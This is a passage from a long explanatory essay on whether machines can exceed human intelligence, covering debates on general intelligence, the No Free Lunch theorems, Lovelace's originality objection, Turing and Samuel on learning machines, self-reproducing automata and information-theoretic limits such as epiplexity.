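Present-day systems look more like machine B than machine A. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel use this unevenness to argue against a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but they refuse to combine the results into one score because any choice of weights would be arbitrary. They point out that this is also a problem for graphs of an "intelligence explosion", which need a quantity of intelligence on the vertical axis.

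Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and the pattern they expect from AI "strange intelligence". They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for machines that far exceed people at some things and fall well short at others. Schneider notes that today's chatbots would have to lose some of their skills to match an ordinary person's profile. Anyone waiting for a humanlike machine as a sign that superhuman ones are close may therefore be surprised.

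A strange intelligence will make mistakes that people would not. Researchers can cause image-recognition software to mislabel a photograph by altering it in ways that no person would notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the software was responding consistently to real features of the image that people cannot see. Critics have taken such failures as proof that the software understands nothing, but optical illusions fool people just as reliably, and nobody concludes from them that people lack general intelligence.

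Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as machines are built differently from brains. This is less convincing, because a machine with an uneven profile is worse at some things than at others, but not necessarily worse than people at any of them. A chess program could be much weaker in endgames than in the rest of the game and still play endgames better than anyone alive.

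### People as specialists

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argues that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. It says that evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed to survive, and that we mistake this for generality because we cannot see our own blind spots. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, who is good at chess only by human standards. Writing a program that plays far better than he does is no longer difficult, so the paper concludes that humans in general are bad at chess.

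They consider artificial general intelligence a flawed goal because definitions that cover every computable task require something no finite system could do, and definitions based on human abilities are not really general. They propose instead *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills.

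This proposal is at least as humbling for humans as AGI, because it requires a machine to be able to surpass us at everything we do and then go further. It also leaves the problem of how to weight different skills. If one system learned languages quickly and laboratory work slowly, and another did the reverse, ranking them by speed would require deciding how much each skill counts. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to define which tasks are useful.

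Their case for specialization rests largely on limited resources. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each gets almost nothing, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those. They doubt that one AI will ever be the best at both folding proteins and folding laundry. But the division of energy matters less if learning one task helps with the next, which they accept happens when tasks share a common structure. A general machine also doesn't have to beat the best specialized machine to surpass people. It could fold proteins less accurately than a dedicated program and still do it far better than any biologist working unaided.

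### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the *No Free Lunch* theorems, the first of which David Wolpert published in 1996. Wolpert showed that all learning methods do equally well on cases they have not seen, if we average over every possible problem and count each problem equally. The theorems are often taken to prove that a general-purpose learner is impossible.

For example, suppose someone writes down four binary digits, reveals the first three, and asks for the fourth. There are 16 possible sequences. One method predicts that the last digit shown will repeat, and another predicts that it will change. After 1, 1, 1, the full sequence must be either 1111 or 1110, so each method is right in one of the two cases. The same is true after any other opening, so each method is right in 8 of the 16 sequences. Any other fixed rule, however clever, is also right in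 8, because across the 16 sequences the first three digits carry no information about the fourth.

The tie depends on weighting all sequences equally. If the digits record whether it rained on four successive days, 1111 is more likely than 1110 in most climates, and the method that predicts a repeat will do better. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, warns against reading the theorems as a claim that all problems really are equally likely. He uses that assumption as a tool for proving other results.

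A similar theorem applies to search, such as looking for the highest point on a map by checking one square at a time. In a real landscape, neighbouring squares have similar heights, so it makes sense to keep going uphill. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a set of possible landscapes that are all equally likely. They show that all search methods perform equally well on average exactly when the set includes every reshuffling of each landscape's heights among its squares. Most of these reshuffled maps look like television static, and walking uphill on them is no better than picking squares at random. The problems people want to solve are unlikely to form such a set.

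Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measured how far real data are from this patternless world using Kolmogorov complexity, the measure of simplicity in Legg and Hutter's formula. A program can shorten at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all strings of a given length by k bits or more. Fewer than one random string in a million can therefore be shortened by even 21 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text, whereas real datasets shrink by far more.

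Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether a learner designed for one subject would work in others. They rearranged tables of data, such as records of advertising clicks and airline delays, into the shape of pictures and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks learned patterns that held for new cases, even though the tables contained nothing like a visual scene. Language models also favoured simple sequences over complex ones, even before any training. A single learner that can represent many kinds of pattern but prefers simple ones may thus do well across many subjects, because the subjects share a simple structure.

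None of this proves that the world had to be orderly. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) describes a continuing argument about what could justify assuming that it is. It quotes the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who thinks that people who count all possibilities equally are themselves "strongly biased", since they are certain in advance that the world is irregular. Wolpert's demand for a justification is a modern form of David Hume's question about why the past should be any guide to the future, and it applies to human learning as much as to machine learning. Averaged over every possible problem, people would do only as well as machines and blind guessing, so the theorem cannot give people an advantage over machines.

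### General in principle

LeCun had put the case against human generality more bluntly in December 2025, when he called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. Demis Hassabis publicly replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree. But he argued that brains, like today's large AI models, are approximately *Turing machines*, idealized computers with unlimited memory that can run any program. He holds that such a system could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

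LeCun had said that people are terrible at chess because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory. But Hassabis found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could have invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that it is far from obvious that brains are even approximately Turing machines, and that it would make little difference if they were, because people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true, but most of those problems are ones nobody could solve or would want to. For example, a rule might give a yes or no answer to every possible combination of 100 yes-or-no facts. There are about 10³⁰ combinations, and a rule without any pattern would require a separate answer for each one, which is more than any brain or existing computer could store. Our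 inability to learn such rules is weak evidence about how general we are on problems that have some structure.

Hassabis's argument doesn't account for the difference between running a program and finding one. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out the steps of any program, but someone has to come up with the program first. An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, and nobody considers it generally intelligent for that reason. Hassabis's other point, the range of things people have invented, is better evidence that human intelligence is general.

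The two sides disagree more about what "general" means than about machines. Hassabis expects AI to match the full range of human abilities, while Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that can learn to exceed people at any of them.

### If people can understand anything

Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, starts from the same idea about Turing machines and reaches a much stronger conclusion. He calls people *universal explainers*, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he writes that "there can be no such thing as a superhuman mind as such". On his view, a machine might think faster or hold more in its working memory, but it could not grasp an idea that people could never understand.

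The argument has two parts, one about hardware and one about software. Deutsch explained the hardware part to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in Patel's *David Deutsch*. The brain can run any program, so its only hardware limits are speed and memory. If somebody builds a computer that exceeds the brain in either, we can use that technology to extend our own thinking.

The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book, includes Deutsch's reply. If we lack speed or memory, he argues, computers can make up for it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He thinks that if we lack something else, part of the world must be inexplicable, and he compares that view to believing in the supernatural.

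It also seems possible that something has an explanation that some minds can follow but human minds cannot. Deutsch rules this out by assuming that explanation is universal in the way computation is, but the universality of computation alone doesn't establish that. One participant in the discussion notes that a person could work through a calculation by hand without understanding the result. Another points out that nobody can wipe a brain and load a new program into it, so its inherited structure may limit the concepts it can form.

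Patel raised a more practical difficulty. By his figures, more than a fifth of American adults cannot do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and he asked whether they too could create the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that those without brain damage could, if they acquired the right knowledge and culture. He may be right, but if people can all have this universal capacity and still differ so much, we can infer very little from it about what anyone will achieve in practice.

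### How much does speed and memory cover?

Deutsch's exception for speed and memory covers most of what people mean by superhuman performance. Deep Blue could examine 100 million chess positions in a second. A person working through them with pencil and paper, at one position a minute, would need about 190 years without sleep. In principle the person could do everything Deep Blue did, but too slowly to finish a game within the time limit.

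The same holds for more creative thinking. Bostrom's speed superintelligence, for example, would fit within Deutsch's exception. One defender of Deutsch, quoted by a reader in the comments on Häggström's *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (2022), estimates that a general AI with 1,000 times the computing power of a brain would be very roughly as good as 1,000 people working on a problem. No individual could compete with such a machine, although the estimate is meant to make it sound less alarming.

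Deutsch answers that people could speed themselves up too. Patel doubted that human memory and speed are so easy to increase, and brain implants that would let a person think 1,000 times faster do not exist. If they did, the enhanced people might keep pace with the machines, while everyone else fell behind both.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, mocks the thesis by arguing that he cannot lose to Carlsen at chess, since he is a universal explainer. A reader objected that Deutsch had never argued anything of the kind. The joke doesn't refute the claim about understanding, because Häggström could understand Carlsen's winning moves afterwards. But Deutsch also wrote that people and AIs will always be equal "in every important sense", and who wins is sometimes important, as in Häggström's own example of a war against robots.

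### What the objections rule out

Among these critics, only Deutsch sets a permanent limit on machines. He argues that they could never understand anything we could not, though they may be faster and remember more. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to stay ahead at some tasks, but new systems could prove that forecast wrong. Their argument against a single scale of intelligence would hold even if machines beat people at everything, since two such machines might still have different strengths that make it impossible to rank one above the other.

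Crane objects to the word "superintelligence" and the scale of intelligence it implies, but leaves open how well machines will perform. Goldfeder and colleagues assume that machines can outperform people and want researchers to aim for that directly.

Deutsch's limit would be hard to test. If a machine produced an explanation that no one could follow, he could always say that people needed more time, more memory or a better teacher. We might never learn whether the explanation was beyond human understanding or just very long.

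## Can a program do anything its makers did not put into it?

The idea that a computer can only give back what people put into it is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She warned readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers, writing that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In her view, it could follow a mathematical analysis but not anticipate new truths.

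On Lovelace's account, the makers have to supply the method but not the results. She points out elsewhere in the notes that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, as long as someone knew the steps. One of her examples is the motion of the Moon. Astronomers had calculated about 295 numbers that describe irregularities in its orbit, but their calculations agreed exactly on only 101 of them and disagreed on whether 14 were positive or negative. She expected the engine to get rid of such errors.

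Later writers have drawn several objections from her remark: that a machine can never surprise us, never learn, and never be the real source of an idea. These are separate claims, since a machine can surprise people without learning anything, as a roulette wheel does.

### Can a machine surprise its makers?

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered the claim about surprise from his own experience. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought that people who deny that machines can surprise us wrongly assume, as philosophers and mathematicians often do, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Working out consequences has merit because it can be hard. The usual axioms of mathematics fit on a page, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove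 Fermat's Last Theorem.

The obvious objection is that surprise depends on the observer and doesn't show where an idea came from. Turing expected critics to credit the surprise to a creative act in his own mind. He answered that being surprised takes the same creative act whether the cause is a person, a book or a machine. This is fair, but it makes surprise equally weak evidence of originality in all three. Turing himself had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another. He defied anyone to predict its replies from the earlier ones, but nobody would call the program original.

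The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix thinks Turing changed the subject when he turned a remark about originating things into one about surprise. In *Computing machinery, surprises and originality*, she distinguishes the *operational autonomy* of a pupil who has mastered long division from *creative autonomy*, the ability to reinterpret what others expect. Her example is AlphaGo, which astonished experts at the board game Go with a move whose value none of them had foreseen. She considers the move "generative" because it made people rethink the game, but not original, because it was one of the many moves the rules allowed.

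Her distinction is useful, but her reason for calling the move unoriginal would also make every sonnet unoriginal, since each sonnet is one of the many strings of words that the rules of the form allow. A human player who had found the same move would have received credit for it.

Turing returned to the subject in May 1951, in a series of BBC radio talks by British computer pioneers. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, compares the surviving transcripts and finds three different responses to Lovelace's view. The physicist Douglas Hartree accepted it. The mathematician Max Newman had reservations, because even a program of moderate length could lead to calculations too complex for its author to predict. Turing granted that a working machine does only what we order it to do, but saw no reason to suppose that we know what the consequences will be. If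 a program did something interesting that its makers had not anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine "had originated something".

### Can it learn?

Turing had a better answer to Lovelace than that machines can surprise us. Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues that we can properly understand his reply to her only in light of his writing on learning machines.

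Turing doubted that a machine would need more than a billion binary digits of storage to hold a convincing conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace for fifty years might write that much, if they never threw anything away. He preferred to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that programmers would need to write only the mechanism and the machine could learn the rest. They would have to try out many such "child machines" and keep the ones that learned best. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to go faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy, while evolution depends on chance mutations.

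A computer can follow fixed rules and still learn. Turing explained this apparent contradiction by distinguishing permanent rules from temporary ones, which learning can change. In Samuel's checkers program, the procedure for adjusting the weights stayed the same, while the weights, and therefore the moves, kept changing.

The teacher could still slip the answers in. In his 1951 lecture *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's experiences so that they automatically built a structure someone had planned in advance. He thought this was almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. He suggested leaving the education to a schoolmaster who knew no details of the machine's inner workings. The mechanic who built it could keep it running but could take no part in the lessons. This suggests that, in practice, we can decide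 whether the makers put a result into a machine by asking whether any of them had that result in mind.

Turing also wanted to give each machine a random element, so that its experiences would not completely determine its behaviour. He knew randomness was not enough. It is easy to build a machine that will eventually make every possible statement, but its output would be worthless because it would make false statements about as often as true ones.

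He compared a mind that gets more out of an idea than went in to an atomic pile, as people then called a nuclear reactor. In a small pile, a neutron from outside sets off a disturbance that dies away. Above a critical size, the disturbance keeps growing. Turing gave no formula, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose each idea leads on average to r further ideas. If r is less than 1, a single idea from outside produces a total of

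1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

ideas, counting itself. That makes 2 ideas if r is 0.5 and 10 if r is 0.9. If r is 1.1, the chain never has to end, and the hundredth round alone would bring about 14,000 new ideas. Turing thought that most human minds were below the critical size and a smallish proportion above it, and he asked whether a machine could be above it too. He admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument, only something "tending to produce belief".

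### Wiener against Samuel

In a lecture in December 1959, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, used learning programs like Samuel's as evidence that machines can be original. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) rejects outright the assumption that people get out of machines only what they put in, and that machines therefore cannot be original. Wiener notes that learning programs for checkers could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours. He considered these programs original in their tactics and even in the detailed weighting of their strategy, but clumsy at finishing off an opponent because they used the same strategy throughout the game.

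Samuel disagreed with this account of his achievement. In his reply in *Science* that September, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

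Wiener and Samuel were partly arguing about different things. Wiener was talking about skill, and the record supports him. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, describes the correct weights as unknown, so he could not have put them in himself. AlphaZero, a much later program, learned without either human-chosen weights or a human list of features. But Samuel's main point was about goals, and it was true of his own program. The program's goal was to win at checkers because he had specified what counted as winning, and nothing in its learning procedure could have changed that goal to winning at chess.

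Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand everything a machine does, but he worried that they might understand it too late to intervene. For example, a factory owner who programmed a bottle plant for maximum output could go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that the plant should have stopped six months earlier. The goal comes entirely from the owner, so Samuel's point about intentions does not remove the danger.

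Samuel ends his reply by saying that anyone who disagrees with him must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and that people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's. Many people who study the brain believe something close to the second, at least about how the brain works. For them, Samuel's argument would show that people originate nothing either, since their genes and upbringing put everything in.

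Samuel never accepted Wiener's view. In draft comments on one of Wiener's early papers, Samuel (1981) accused the later Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He still held that computers embody their makers' shortcomings and have no will of their own. Much earlier, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) had recalled hearing at conferences that a computer does only what its program tells it to do, "except when it goes wrong". He thought the cliché was becoming less convincing now that computers could play checkers and prove elementary theorems.

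### Can it be the source of an idea?

In 2001 Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci tried to turn Lovelace's remark into a test. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, they criticize Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, for rewarding shallow tricks by programmers. A machine passes their *Lovelace Test* if it produces something and its designer cannot explain how. The machine must be able to repeat the process, so a hardware fault does not count. Lifeboat Foundation's *Machines with Minds?* points out that programs often surprise their authors, and that a machine passes only if its author still cannot explain the result in hindsight.

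Samuel's program would fail. He could read off the weights and show why one move scored higher than another.

It is harder to say whether a person would pass, because a person has no designer to question. If the poet Emily Dickinson's parents take the designer's place, she passes, but so does any child who says something odd. She would fail with the same poem if the examiner were a neuroscientist of the distant future who could trace it from one nerve cell to the next.

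Large neural networks raise the same difficulty. The engineers who train a language model usually cannot explain in detail how it arrived at a particular sentence, so on a strict standard of explanation the model passes the test every day, even when the sentence is dull or false. They can always give a general explanation based on the training data and the procedure that adjusted the parameters, and if that is enough, no machine will ever pass. The result depends on how much the examiner knows and how much detail they demand, which is also the weakness of using surprise as the criterion. According to R&D World, the computer scientist Mark Riedl found the test's terms too unclear to measure. He proposed a version in which the evaluator sets constraints on what the machine must create and need not judge whether the result is surprising.

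The philosopher Margaret Boden asked instead what kind of novelty a result contains. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) treats creativity as an ordinary part of human intelligence that comes in three forms. *Combinational* creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. *Exploratory* creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted style or set of rules, such as a new opening in chess. *Transformational* creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. In geometry, for example, mathematicians assumed for two thousand years that through any point outside a given line there is exactly one line parallel to it. When some of them gave up this assumption, they discovered new geometries.

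A program cannot break its permanent rules, but it may still manage transformational creativity by changing its other rules. A program that composes tunes in a single key will never leave that key, while one that can also rewrite its rule about keys might. A sceptic can say that the second program is only exploring a larger space that its programmer laid out. A composer also explores a space of existing possibilities, though, since the composer's brain must have been capable of the new style all along. Whether something counts as exploration or transformation depends on which rules we choose to treat as fixed.

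Boden holds that AI can model all three forms, in some cases with impressive results, and that whether a computer is "really" creative is a philosophical question without a clear answer. In *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, she expected that, in practice, it would be harder for computers to judge new ideas than to generate them. Turing's machine that makes every possible statement is the extreme case, because it doesn't judge any of them. Samuel's program had an easier task because the result of a checkers game could be used to judge its play, whereas a theory or a novel has no final score.

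### Can something simple make something more complicated?

A more general form of the objection would apply to factories as well as programs. The mathematician John von Neumann discussed it in lectures in December 1949, published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He noticed that two opposite conclusions each seem obvious. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another apparently needs a full description of the product plus instructions for building it, so each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. Yet living things copy themselves, and today's organisms descend from vastly simpler ones that could not have contained a description of them.

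He used "complication" to mean how difficult and involved an object's actions can be, not how many parts it has. That is close to the meaning needed for this question.

Von Neumann worked on the puzzle by imagining a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts of about a dozen kinds. Some carry signals, and others contract like muscles, weld parts together or cut them apart. A general *constructor* reads a description of any machine and builds it from these parts. A *copier* duplicates the description. If we join the two and give them a description of the joined pair, they can build another pair and give it a copy of the description, so the new pair can do the same. The constructor can be simpler than the machines it builds, because the description is separate and can be as long as necessary.

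Someone or something still has to produce the longer description. In evolution, copying errors change it at random and selection keeps the changes that work. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, explains that von Neumann wanted machines that could become more complex in this way and do useful tasks besides copying themselves.

Von Neumann concluded that there must be a critical size below which machines can make only simpler machines. Machines above that size can make equally or more complicated ones, and the process can become "explosive". He thought the threshold would be in the millions for the parts he had in mind, but he had no good estimate and called his own idea of complication "vague, unscientific, and imperfect". The threshold is therefore a conjecture, but we know from evolution that simple things can lead to more complicated ones.

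In *Self-improving AI*, J. Storrs Hall (2007) asks whether learning has a similar threshold, a level of ability above which a program could go on improving itself without limit. He calls von Neumann's version the "complexity barrier". He notes that being able to build its equal would not be enough, since a machine might do that and get no further. Many AI researchers doubted that such a level existed. They called the belief in it the *bootstrap fallacy*, because for fifty years every program that was supposed to improve itself had learned for a while and then stopped. Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko came closest, but they also stopped improving.

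There were more general reasons for doubt. Chimpanzees learn but will never build an artificial chimpanzee, and people may have a similar limit. Learning quickly also requires strong assumptions about what there is to learn, which make a learner less general.

Hall replied that evolution faced the same difficulty and did not stop at single-celled life. His main example was the scientific community. Individual scientists age, forget things and become set in their ways, but the community keeps learning and replaces its own assumptions when they fail. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, he argued, they can build a community of such machines. This is a good reason to reject the bootstrap fallacy as a general law, but it does not show that improvement can continue forever. Nobody knows whether science has a limit, and science has grown partly by adding people and instruments,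 not by making each scientist cleverer.

In 2007, Hall observed that research on programs that write programs had largely died out, and he predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. Programming instead became one of the first skilled jobs that AI did well.

### Can an effect exceed its cause?

These objections resemble the old philosophical principle that an effect cannot contain more than its cause. René Descartes used a version of it in 1641 to argue that only God could have given him the idea of God. People do not apply the principle to strength, since they build cranes that lift more than a person can. Its defenders need to explain why intelligence is different.

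Evolution is the hardest case for those who think a program can do only what its makers put into it, because evolution produced intelligent animals without being intelligent itself. Teaching is a more familiar case. Newman taught Turing at Cambridge, and Turing went on to invent the universal computing machine, which Newman had not taught him. Turing wondered how anyone could be sure that their original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching. Even if it was, the work can go beyond what was taught.

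A defender can answer that we have left out most of the cause. Evolution had billions of years, countless organisms and an environment that killed the ones that did not fit. Turing had his own brain, other books and time to think. If we count all of this, the principle that an effect cannot exceed its cause may well be true, and information theory has a precise result of this kind about what can be learned from data. But a machine's full cause includes not only its programmers but also the games it played, the data it learned from and more calculation than a person could do in a lifetime. The principle therefore does not limit a machine to the abilities of its makers.

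## Does information theory confine a machine to what it was given?

Two theorems about information, one on data and one on programs, seem to put the old principle that an effect cannot exceed its cause into mathematical form. People have used both to argue that a machine cut off from the world could never make itself more intelligent. Both theorems are correct, so the dispute is over what they imply about intelligence.

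### What the theorems state

Information theory measures information by how much uncertainty it removes. Learning the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit. Suppose we don't see the toss (X) but hear a report (Y) from a witness who is right 90 percent of the time. The *mutual information* I(X;Y) is the average number of bits the report gives us about the toss, about 0.53 in this case.

If the report reaches us only through a second person, who also gets it right 90 percent of the time, what we hear (Z) matches the toss 82 percent of the time and is worth only 0.32 bits. The *data-processing inequality* is the general rule. If X affects Y, Y affects Z, and Z has no other connection with X, then

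I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. The information that Y and Z together carry about X can be added up in either order:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

Here I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z adds about X for someone who already knows Y. It is zero because all the information Z has about X came from Y. So I(X;Z) equals I(X;Y) minus I(X;Y|Z), and I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative.

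To apply this to AI, let X be some part of the world, Y the training data and Z the trained model. If the model has no other source of information about X, it cannot contain more information about X than the data did, however clever the training method. The theorem does not account for how hard the information is to extract. For example, the product of two huge primes contains complete information about both primes, even if no computer could ever find them.

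The other theorem uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length K(x) of the shortest program that outputs x. If a program f turns x into f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on x or f. The reason is simple. One way to produce f(x) is to produce x and then run f on it, and c covers the instructions for joining the two steps. The first trillion digits of pi therefore have very low complexity, because a short program can compute them. This theorem assumes that f has no source of true randomness, and it ignores running time completely.

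### The argument that a closed system cannot improve

By the Kolmogorov bound, a program that writes its own successor without observing anything can make that successor more complex than itself by at most a constant. If greater intelligence required greater complexity, the program could never build anything much more intelligent than itself.

The data-processing inequality leads to a similar argument about language models. Suppose a model generates text, a new model trains only on that text, and the cycle repeats. Each new model gets all its information about the world through the previous one, so that information cannot grow from one model to the next.

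Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, answers the first argument in *Complexity and Intelligence*. He accepts that a closed system cannot raise its Kolmogorov complexity but denies that it must do so to become more intelligent. Adding "a bucket of random bits" to a machine would raise its complexity without making it any better at mathematics. He also imagines a program that simulates evolution among 10⁴⁴ competing organisms and prints the winner. The winner may be extremely capable, but it is no more complex than the program, because running the program again would reproduce it.

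His most extreme example is a 400-bit program, about fifty characters of text, that simulates a universe. Life evolves there, develops science and spreads between galaxies. By Kolmogorov's measure, that civilization contains only 400 bits. The person who wrote the program would be far more complex, because describing one particular brain takes many more bits. But that person would be much less able to solve problems than the civilization.

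No one could run that program, so the example shows only that low complexity is compatible with great ability. The same is true of real software. A program such as AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself, has almost the same Kolmogorov complexity after one game as after 10²⁰, because the two descriptions differ only in the number of games. Someone who wants a strong opponent today would still much prefer the version that has played 10²⁰ games.

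A better program can even be simpler. A program that predicts the path of a thrown ball using the equation of a parabola is shorter and more accurate than one that stores a hundred measurements and joins them with straight lines.

The closed-system argument is partly right. If someone tosses a coin in another room, a machine with no access to the result cannot learn it by thinking harder or by building a more intelligent successor. A machine must learn by observation any fact that does not follow from the information it already has. But that information has a great many consequences, and neither theorem measures how many of them the machine has worked out.

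### Information for an observer with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that takes computing power into account. They start with an observer who can do only a fixed amount of calculation, T, and wants to describe some data as briefly as possible. The description has two parts. One is a program P that predicts the data by giving each possibility a probability. The other is whatever detail the program fails to predict, which takes log₂(1/P(x)) bits. The observer picks the program that minimizes the average total,

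|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

where |P| is the program's length in bits. They call the length of the best program the data's *epiplexity*, and the unpredicted remainder its *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures structure that the observer can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what looks random to that observer.

For example, suppose three programs can describe a file of a million bits.

| Program | Length in bits | Bits left unpredicted | Total | Calculation needed |
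|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin toss | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | Very little |
| Knows many patterns in the file | 200,000 | 500,000 | 700,000 | Moderate |
| Recreates the process that made the file | 300 | 0 | 300 | Enormous |

An observer with unlimited time would choose the last program and conclude that the file contained almost nothing. An observer limited to a moderate amount of calculation has to learn the patterns instead, so the file's epiplexity is 200,000 bits. In this way, a simple process can produce data that contains more to learn than the process itself does.

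Computation can also create apparent randomness. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random key into a long string of digits that no efficient program can tell from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for such programs, the string has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity. By Shannon's measure, the string contains no more information than the key. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, although much of modern cryptography relies on them.

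Finding the best possible program is impractical, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much the networks learn. Their simpler method plots the *loss*, a measure of how badly the network predicts each new piece of data, during training. They then measure the area between the curve and its final level. If the data are random, the loss never falls and the area is zero. If the data follow an easy pattern, the loss drops at once and the area is small. A large area means the network kept learning. This method isn't rigorous, but it usually ranks datasets in much the same order as their slower, more exact method.

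### Three very similar rules

They tested the idea on *cellular automata*, rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to specify one. They gave a language model a random row of 64 cells, and it had to predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | A cell's new value | Apparent randomness | Learnable structure |
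|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Very high | Almost none |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, the pattern just moves along the row, and the model quickly learned to predict it. Under rule 30, the model made no progress. Rule 54 produces shapes that travel and collide in regular ways, and the model's predictions kept improving as it trained. The programs that generated the three patterns were almost identical and did the same amount of calculation, but only rule 54 produced much that the model could learn.

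The data-processing inequality still holds in all three cases, because running the rule adds no information about the random starting row. The model learned from rule 54 how the rule behaves over many steps, which follows entirely from the rule but takes a lot of computation to work out.

How much structure there is to learn depends on the observer. In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues let some models work through the intermediate steps one at a time. Once such a model had enough compute, it apparently learned the rule itself and applied it repeatedly, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. The weaker models had used the catalogue of shapes in place of a calculation they lacked the compute to do. Finzi and colleagues expect such a drop to be uncommon with natural data, because the simplest complete description might be a simulation of physics that no one could run.

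A large amount of learnable structure is not always useful, but chess offers some evidence that it can be. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same games written in two ways, with the moves either before or after the final position. Predicting the moves from the final position is harder, and models trained to do this learned more structure. After further training on new tasks, they did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging how far ahead a player was. Mutual information and Kolmogorov complexity hardly depend on the order of the data, so no one could have predicted a difference from either.

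Finzi and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that epiplexity can grow without limit, but their proof guarantees only that it grows with the logarithm of the data's size, which is very slow. The evidence for large amounts of structure comes instead from experiments in training neural networks.

### Learning an inference that nobody made

A model that predicts text may also need skills that nobody used to write it. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in which a detective names the killer near the end of a murder mystery. To predict that name from the clues, a model has to solve the crime. The author may not have needed to solve it, having chosen the killer first and invented the clues afterwards.

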